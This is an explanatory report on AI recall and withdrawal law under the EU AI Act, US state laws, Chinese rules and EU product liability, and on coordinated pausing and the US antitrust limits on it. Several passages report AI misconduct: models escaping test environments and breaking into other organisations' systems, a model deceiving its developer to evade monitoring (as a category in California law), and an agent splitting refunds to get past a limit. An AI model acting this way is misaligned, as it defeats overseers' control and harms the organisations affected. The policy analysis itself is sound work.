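The shop should also build the $50 limit into the payment system, which would reject any larger refund without a staff code. The limit should apply to the whole order, or the agent could issue a $150 refund as three payments of $50. The shop can add a daily limit too. The agent normally issues about 30 small refunds a day, worth $900 in total. With a daily limit of $1,500, it could pay out at most $3,000 in a weekend, whichever model it used.

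## What the law requires and who can order a withdrawal

The shoe shop chose to switch off its refund tool, and the developer chose to warn the shop. In December 2026, few laws would have forced either to act. Most AI laws apply only to certain kinds of product, or require a report only after something has gone badly wrong, so they often do not cover a fault found in testing. The European Union has the broadest powers to take AI products off the market, but several of the duties behind those powers do not apply yet.

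### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Some are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. Others are part of products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. An ordinary appointment assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first would.

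Article 20 of the Act comes closest to a general recall duty. A provider that has reason to think one of its high-risk systems breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. That reason could be a complaint or a test of a newer model that shares the fault. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, and Article 79 lets national authorities order a correction, withdrawal or recall.

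| Provision | Whom to tell | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20: provider corrects or recalls | Distributors and, where relevant, deployers and importers; also the authorities if people are at risk | Immediately | December 2, 2027 for the listed uses; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 26: deployer suspends use | The provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay | The same dates |
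| Article 73: provider reports an incident | The authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026 |
| Article 79: authority orders a remedy | The Commission and other EU countries, if the problem crosses borders | At most 15 working days for the company to comply | August 2, 2026 |

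The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 73 formally applies, but without those rules it is hard to see which provider would have to report under it before December 2027.

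Many older products will escape these duties even then. A high-risk system that goes on the market before the rules start will come under them only if its design later changes significantly, and the Omnibus extends this exception to new units of the same type. A hiring tool launched in 2026 could still be on sale in 2035 without its provider having any duty to recall it under Article 20. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, August 2, 2030. Tests of a new model often produce findings about these older products. The exception also gives providers an incentive to make small patches instead of significant redesigns, which would bring the whole system under the Act.

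If a national authority finds that a dangerous system breaks the Act, it must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. According to a recital to the Act (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024), this procedure is for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. Until the high-risk rules start, an authority can use the procedure against a chatbot that pretends to be human, but has no clear basis for using it against a faulty hiring tool.

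One prohibition already requires some companies to correct products in use. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Under a recital to the Omnibus, providers should take reasonable corrective measures when they observe or hear of people getting past those safeguards. If a company testing a new image generator found a jailbreak that also made its older one undress people in photographs, it would probably have to strengthen the older product's safeguards at once.

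AI inside a physical product may also come under older safety laws. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers to deal with dangerous consumer products, by recall if necessary, and to inform consumers and authorities. A talking teddy bear like FoloToy's would be subject to EU product safety law no matter which company's model it used.

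### Whether the Commission can have a model withdrawn

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

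Under *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. The Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

Lawyers disagree about how strong this power is. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its greatest power is to impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reads Article 93 as a power to require withdrawal or recall. Article 93's wording supports Lawfare on what the Commission may demand. Ignoring such a request is itself an offence under Article 101, punishable by a fine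 of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million.

Scannell has a stronger point about what happens if a company refuses. Under Article 79, a national authority can itself ban a system, but Article 93 contains no similar step for a model. A fine also cannot bring back downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The Commission also has few people to carry out investigations. The unit responsible for these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

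The Commission has firmer powers over some finished products. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the model. For these systems, the Office has the powers of a national authority, including withdrawal and recall. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company obeys, but it still needs to find a breach of the Act.

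As a result, two products with the same fault may have different supervisors. If a developer sells its own assistant in France and a French software firm sells another built on the same model, the AI Office supervises the developer's assistant and a French authority supervises the software firm's. A danger in a widely used model could therefore involve the AI Office and authorities in many countries.

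The software firm has some rights against the developer. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give downstream providers up-to-date information about a model's capabilities and limits. A newly found fault could make that information out of date, though the article sets no deadline for an urgent warning. If the developer breaks this duty, the firm can complain to the European Commission.

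### What the code of practice adds

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with Article 55; otherwise, they must convince the Commission another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

The code turns "without undue delay" into numbers. The time runs from when a company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

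| Incident | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | Within 5 days |
| A death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Within 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider reporting an incident to be an admission of wrongdoing.

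These time limits are short by 2026 standards. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach at least four weeks after its security team recorded it. If a similar breach in Europe had counted as serious, the AI Office would have expected a first report within five days.

Another part of the code matters more for a danger that has not yet caused an incident. Companies that sign the code promise to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to act if they are not. The measures include keeping a model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it, "as necessary". This promise about products in use is clearer than anything in most companies' own safety frameworks. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and a fault that loses clinic appointments would probably be too small to count as a systemic risk.

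### The dispute over testing before release

The EU AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 2 excludes this work from the Act's scope, and that Article 3 excludes models used only for research or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model.

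This became a practical problem in summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On a broad reading of the exemption, the AI Office had no authority over the models because they were in testing.

There are several arguments against that reading. Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The exemption does not cover real-world tests, and a model that reaches a real company's servers has in practice left the laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told MLex that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" in such cases.

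The European Commission has suggested another argument, that a company's internal use of its own model might count as placing it on the market, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this some support. A model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. However, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as happening in the Union, so a test on computers in California may not qualify.

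The Commission told MLex that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law updated if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape from tests.

It also matters which models were involved, because the exemption is for work done before release. According to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model, and the firm describes only the more powerful one as unreleased. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 as well as a newer research model. A company would find it harder to rely on the exemption for a model it was already selling.

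The Commission had been gathering information but had not opened a formal case by early December. Its officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of the incidents before the public found out (Euronext). The officials also said that developers should have tools to monitor their models for security risks (Foo, 2026). The two companies then supplied documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

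On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. The Commission would test that view in an investigation, and the companies could challenge the outcome in court.

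The exemption matters less for recalls than this dispute suggests, because it may cover the testing of a new model but doesn't cover an older model that customers already use. If a test of the new model shows that the old one has the same systemic risk, the developer has to address it in the old one, even if the test itself was exempt.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and has extra rules for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

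Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident apply only if someone has been harmed: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind, which can occur before anyone is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the law excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out, where developers are most likely to see it.

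California avoids some of the EU's uncertainty about unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. State officials may therefore learn of a danger before a model is released.

California's SB 53 does not let anyone order a recall. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the framework promised to withdraw a model under certain conditions, and the developer kept it on sale when those conditions were met, California could fine it. But the developer could weaken the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able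 to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also applies to large developers and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators dropped that ban when they rewrote the act to resemble California's, and the final version gives no one the power to order a recall.

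Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could discover that a developer had ignored a known danger in an older product, but the audit itself does not take a model off the market.

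### One finding under EU and Californian rules

Suppose clinics in Lyon and Los Angeles use appointment assistants built on the same model. The model is powerful enough to fall under Article 55 in Europe and SB 53 in California, and its developer has signed the EU code. While testing a new model, the developer finds the calendar fault.

| What the developer learns | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
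| The unreleased model deletes appointments in tests | No incident to report | No incident to report |
| The older model has the same fault, and clinics have lost appointments | Probably no duty to recall, because the assistant is not high-risk; the information given to software firms may need correcting | No duty to report or recall |
| A patient has died after losing an urgent scan | Report to the AI Office without undue delay, and within 10 days under the code | Report within 15 days if this counts as loss of control; within 24 hours if other patients are in imminent danger |
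| Further patients are at risk, and the developer leaves the model on sale | The Commission may request a withdrawal and fine the developer for refusing | Nobody can order a withdrawal under SB 53; the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the law |

The third row is less certain in California than in Europe. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths an AI system causes indirectly, so a death resulting from a missed scan could qualify. But SB 53 requires a loss of control that caused the death, and the developer could argue that a model that wrongly deletes a calendar entry has malfunctioned but remained under control.

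The larger problem is that incident reports can come too late to prevent harm. If the developer confirms the fault in the older model on day 1 and the first patient dies on day 20, the EU report is due by day 30 and the Californian one by day 35, assuming the developer hears of the death at once. Neither law would have required an incident report during the 19 days in which a warning could have saved the patient. The software firms and clinics would have depended on the developer choosing to warn them, or on a contract that required it to.

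### Federal testing and federal bills

Congress has not passed a general law on recalling AI models. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

In practice, a company may not feel free to ignore the government. The Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from supplying Fable 5 to foreign nationals, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), described the result as licensing in all but name. Cooperating with the government does not guarantee that a company will avoid restrictions,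 since US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

The framework covers unreleased models. It does not require anyone to check older products or warn other developers when government testers find a danger in a new model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework operates, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials share such findings informally.

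Several proposals would give the government clearer powers, including two bills that have not become law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

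Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The hearing would give the developer a chance to dispute the evidence, a chance Anthropic did not have before the order on Fable 5. But the threshold is too high for the government to use the power for most of the faults that lead to recalls of ordinary products.

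### China's rules on harmful output

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in effect since August 2023, require companies that offer these services to the public to act promptly when they discover illegal content. A company must stop generating and transmitting the content, delete it, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. It must also report to the authorities. If users are doing something illegal with the service, the company must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, keep records and report that too.

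These duties can apply even if no one has been hurt. But they depend on whether content is illegal, and Chinese law forbids much political speech, so a model that produces banned criticism of the government would trigger them more clearly than one that silently cancels a patient's appointment. The measures also exclude companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a danger in an unreleased model does not by itself require a report.

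Chinese authorities can order a company to correct its service, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies block it. The government can therefore withdraw a hosted product quickly. The measures do not require the company to warn other developers whose models may produce the same output.

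### Product liability in the EU from December 9, 2026

Liability law differs from a recall order in that a court decides after harm occurs whether the company has to pay for it, though the prospect of paying may persuade the company to act earlier. The EU's new *Product Liability Directive* applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and EU countries had until that date to write it into national law.

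The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can be death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of private property or data. In the calendar example, a patient who became seriously ill after a lost scan could bring a claim, but the clinic could not use the directive to recover its lost income.

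The patient could sue the software firm that made the assistant. If the fault came from the model, its developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The directive helps claimants who cannot easily obtain technical evidence. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of release. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew. If the product stays under the manufacturer's control after release, as a hosted model does, the test also covers that later period. EU countries may restrict or remove this defence in some circumstances.

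Suppose the developer releases the appointment model in January 2027 and discovers the calendar fault in June, while testing the model's successor. If a patient is harmed in July, the developer cannot claim that the fault was undiscoverable, because it had already discovered it. A patient harmed in February would have a harder case, but could argue that anyone could have run the same test with a full calendar before the release. In both cases, the date of the finding and the developer's records of it would be important evidence.

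A manufacturer can usually also defend itself by showing that the product was probably not defective when it first went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not order companies to issue updates, but a developer that knows how to repair its hosted model and leaves the old version running may have to compensate people harmed by that version. The developer has a stronger defence if a customer fails to install an update on a downloaded copy.

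Under the new directive, courts must consider recalls when deciding whether a product was defective, although a recall alone does not create a presumption that it was. Models on sale by December 9 may remain under the 1985 rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. A substantial change to such a model after that date could bring it under the new directive.

### Whether a developer must warn its rivals

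None of these AI laws requires a developer to warn a rival whose model may pose the same danger. Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires notice to distributors, deployers, importers and authorities, but not to competitors. Articles 55 and 73 and the American state laws require reports to authorities, and the Chinese measures require a report to the government.

If a company trains its own models but also sells a product built on a rival's model, it is a downstream provider of the rival's model, and Article 53 entitles it to up-to-date information about that model. The article does not entitle it to a warning about its own models, even if they have the same fault.

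Another EU law, the *Cyber Resilience Act*, will require some warnings in the opposite direction. It covers software and connected devices, though generally not software that customers use only over the internet. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a security vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If an AI developer found a vulnerability in another developer's filter that it used in such a product, it would have to tell that developer, but the law would not require it to tell the other companies that use the filter.

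Authorities that receive a report could warn other developers, but these laws do not give those developers a right to be warned. The EU AI Act requires officials to protect the confidential information and trade secrets they receive. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without naming companies. A competitor with the same weakness might learn of an incident from the summary, but too late and with too little detail to test its own products.

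## Why coordinated withdrawal is difficult

A developer cannot make its rivals act on a warning. If they keep selling products with the same flaw, the developer may achieve little by withdrawing its own, because people can switch to theirs.

Suppose three developers sell models with the same jailbreak, and criminals use each model for 100 attacks a month. When a developer withdraws its model, 70% of that model's harmful use moves to rivals and the rest stops. All of these numbers are invented. The first withdrawal removes 30% of the harm done with that model, which is only 10% of the total:

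| Models withdrawn | Attacks that stop | Attacks that continue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 |
| One | 30 | 270 |
| Two | 60 | 240 |
| All three | Nearly 300 | Very few |

If criminals who are willing to switch use whichever model is left, as assumed in the table, the last withdrawal stops about four times as many attacks as the first two together. Most of the attacks can therefore continue if one developer does not withdraw its model.

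Honest customers also switch to other products after a withdrawal. A clinic that loses its appointment assistant may buy another one with the same calendar fault, which leaves its patients no better off.

How much use would shift to other models depends on how good they are and how easily people can get them. Other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not stop a criminal who wanted that help. If only one model has a dangerous ability, almost nobody can switch, and its developer can prevent most of the harm by acting alone.

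A developer that withdraws a product alone loses business, so each has a reason to wait for the others. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none of them could be confident the others would follow.

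### Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing together

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop together. Both worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons.
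2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and makes it safer. The others improve their safeguards where necessary.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach a set safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

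A pause covers training, new releases and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. Because this is so drastic, Alaga and Schuett want it only for rare and severe dangers, but they do not specify where to set the threshold or how similar two models must be.

They describe four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests the models | How other developers find out | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when to restart |
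|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Developers publish their results | Nobody, though whistleblowers may speak up | Each developer |
| By agreement | An outside auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, who can claim penalties under the contract | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
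| By law | An outside auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the voluntary version the easiest to introduce but the least desirable, because a developer could keep bad results secret or ignore public pressure. They find the shared auditor especially promising. They want a law eventually, partly so that a democratic government takes part in decisions about public safety.

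A shared auditor would have a list of everyone to warn, as Irregular did in summer 2026. But relying on one supplier is also dangerous, since Irregular's faulty test environment gave four developers the same problem. Developers may also hesitate to let one organisation decide when they can earn money from their models.

A leading developer could abuse the scheme by triggering a pause to hold back its rivals, and one that has fallen behind could do the same to catch up. Developers might also train models to pass the tests without making them safer. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and keeping some test questions secret, but neither measure would help much if developers honestly disagreed about whether a result was dangerous.

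A pause might also slow AI development less than it appears to. Developers could spend it improving their methods on small models and then make a sudden leap in capability when it ends. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so even a developer that does only safety work during the pause may end up with a more powerful model. If developers pause several times over dangers that turn out to be minor, people may stop believing the warnings.

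Chinese companies could also use a pause to catch up. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this unlikely because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build the most advanced models. The last reason has not held up. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress in 2026 that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A six-week pause would use up roughly a quarter to a third of the remaining lead.

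Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, because nobody had tried it. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This shows strong support for a developer pausing its own work, but gives little indication of whether the experts think rivals should have to pause too.

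### Pausing products that people already use

The fear of falling behind China is weaker when developers suspend products but continue their research, because they lose income but can keep training new models. A suspension is harder on customers, who may have patients waiting or orders to ship when the product stops.

Deciding which products to include is also easier. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models by their design, size, training data or computing power. The developer of a product already on sale can simply run the test from the risk notice.

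A joint suspension can take away customers' best fallback. A clinic whose AI assistant stops working can normally switch to another developer's. If every developer with a similar model suspends it on the same day, the clinic has to use the telephone, and the few remaining products may not have capacity for every customer.

In the earlier example of three developers with the same jailbreak, withdrawing all three models prevented expected harm of $270,000 a day at a cost of $120,000 a day, or $40,000 for each model. This assumed that withdrawing a model costs the same whether or not the others are withdrawn. If customers have no alternative, the cost might double to $80,000 for each model. The net gain would then fall from $150,000 a day to $30,000, and at $90,000 for each model there would be no gain.

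A shared restriction may therefore be better than a shared withdrawal. Suppose each developer can install a filter for $5,000 a day, and together the filters remove 80% of the harm. They would prevent expected harm of $216,000 a day at a cost of $15,000, a net gain of $201,000, and customers would keep their products. Withdrawal would still make sense if no filter worked, or if the remaining 20% of the harm included an irreversible disaster.

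Each developer could restart when its own product passes the test, rather than waiting for the others. This would reward the developer that repairs its model fastest. But a developer in a hurry may test too little, so someone else should repeat the test.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal in the United States

US antitrust (competition) law makes it risky for developers to agree to withdraw products together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means they look at the facts of the case and weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

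Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", or automatically, without considering the reasons for them. One is an agreement between competitors to limit output. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, for example, customers pay more for each loaf. A coordinated pause looks similar because competitors agree to stop making or selling a product.

Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition harmed their profession.

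AI developers might persuade a court that a well-designed pause differs from the engineers' ban. The ban applied to every project, dangerous or not, while the pause would apply only after a model failed a test. The possible harm from AI is also much greater and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Felstead thinks a court might view such a pause more favorably, but a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation.

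The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. If each developer reads a public warning and decides for itself to suspend its product, there is no agreement and little risk. A contract between developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still stops another's sales.

Suppose three developers want a joint suspension that each can rely on. Their contract defines which test result triggers it, requires them to tell one another within a day, lets an auditor inspect their systems, and fines any company that restarts early. These terms assure each company that it will not be the only one losing customers, but they would also give a plaintiff written proof of what each company agreed to do. Vaguer terms would reduce that legal risk but make it harder for the companies to trust one another.

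Companies that lose an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage they caused. Suppose a million subscribers each pay $20 for a month in which the companies illegally withhold a product. If a court decides that the subscribers lost the full $20 million, the companies could owe $60 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government does not.

### The lawsuit over the September 2026 slowdown

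Public support for a slowdown can be enough to draw a lawsuit. On September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for developers to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably in public. On September 18, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

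*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs use even the companies' attempts to stay within the law as evidence against them. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the request shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that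 going ahead without a waiver shows intent.

These are only allegations. A court may decide that approving of an essay does not amount to an agreement, and the executives' general support for a slower pace falls far short of a contract to withdraw a product. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own. A developer that wants rivals to follow its example still has reason to be careful about what it says publicly.

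### Warnings, official guidance and new laws

Developers can reduce the risk by sharing facts and leaving each company to make its own decisions. Alaga and Schuett advise them not to discuss plans to pause, encourage others to pause, or share commercially sensitive details. A notice about the calendar fault could describe the conditions, the test and a possible repair. The sender should not offer to suspend its product on Monday if the recipient does the same.

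Fear of antitrust law has limited even the warnings that AI companies give each other. Meserole told Congress that members of the Frontier Model Forum had been cautious about discussing how to detect distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it at all. The Forum's information-sharing agreement therefore does not cover some useful discussions.

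Warnings also do not solve the substitution problem. In the example with three developers, each was already 90% sure of the danger and still had a reason to keep selling. Better information helps most when a developer has underestimated the risk or can make a cheap repair without waiting for anyone else.

Government agencies could explain which kinds of cooperation they will not challenge. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. In March, Felstead (2026) suggested in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the two agencies issue new guidelines that cover AI safety.

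The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry and asked for public comments. *The Prompt* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that they were still updating the guidelines in July 2026. RAND and several other research organisations asked them to cover cooperation on AI security, but Just Security reported that they had issued no guidance on the subject. In November the Chamber asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needs special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption and many wanted guidance, which suggests that the agencies had not settled the question.

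One expert on the panel warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that keep competitors out. Another objected that weighing safety against competition is beyond the agencies' expertise and may conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision. Guidance could avoid part of this problem by describing the narrow cases in which a court would probably apply the rule of reason.

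A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a particular plan. These often take months. Developers could use one to get a standing procedure approved in advance, but a company that has just found a dangerous jailbreak cannot wait months for permission to contact its rivals. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

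Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Cybersecurity companies had the same problem. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about attacks, but many companies remained uncertain until Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

Felstead suggests amending an existing law that protects joint research from being automatically illegal and from triple damages. The law excludes agreements that limit output, and the amendment would allow temporary limits tied to a specific danger. A stronger option would be a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. Developers that obey such a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Congress would still have to choose the threshold, and a law about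 new models might not cover those already on sale.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would protect voluntary cooperation on six kinds of risk. These include weapons of mass destruction, serious threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Companies could share information, help one another and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and prove in any later lawsuit that they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk.

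The bill fits new models better than recalls. It covers risks from AI in use, and its protection for assistance might extend to a joint repair. But suspending a product that customers already have does not clearly count as delaying its release, so Congress should mention suspension explicitly. The calendar fault would fall outside the bill because it is too minor. Just Security's article strongly supports the bill, which its writers helped shape through the Law Reform Institute.

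A broad antitrust exemption looks politically unlikely. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, but Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar reaction from the administration. "Moat-digging" here means that large companies want the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

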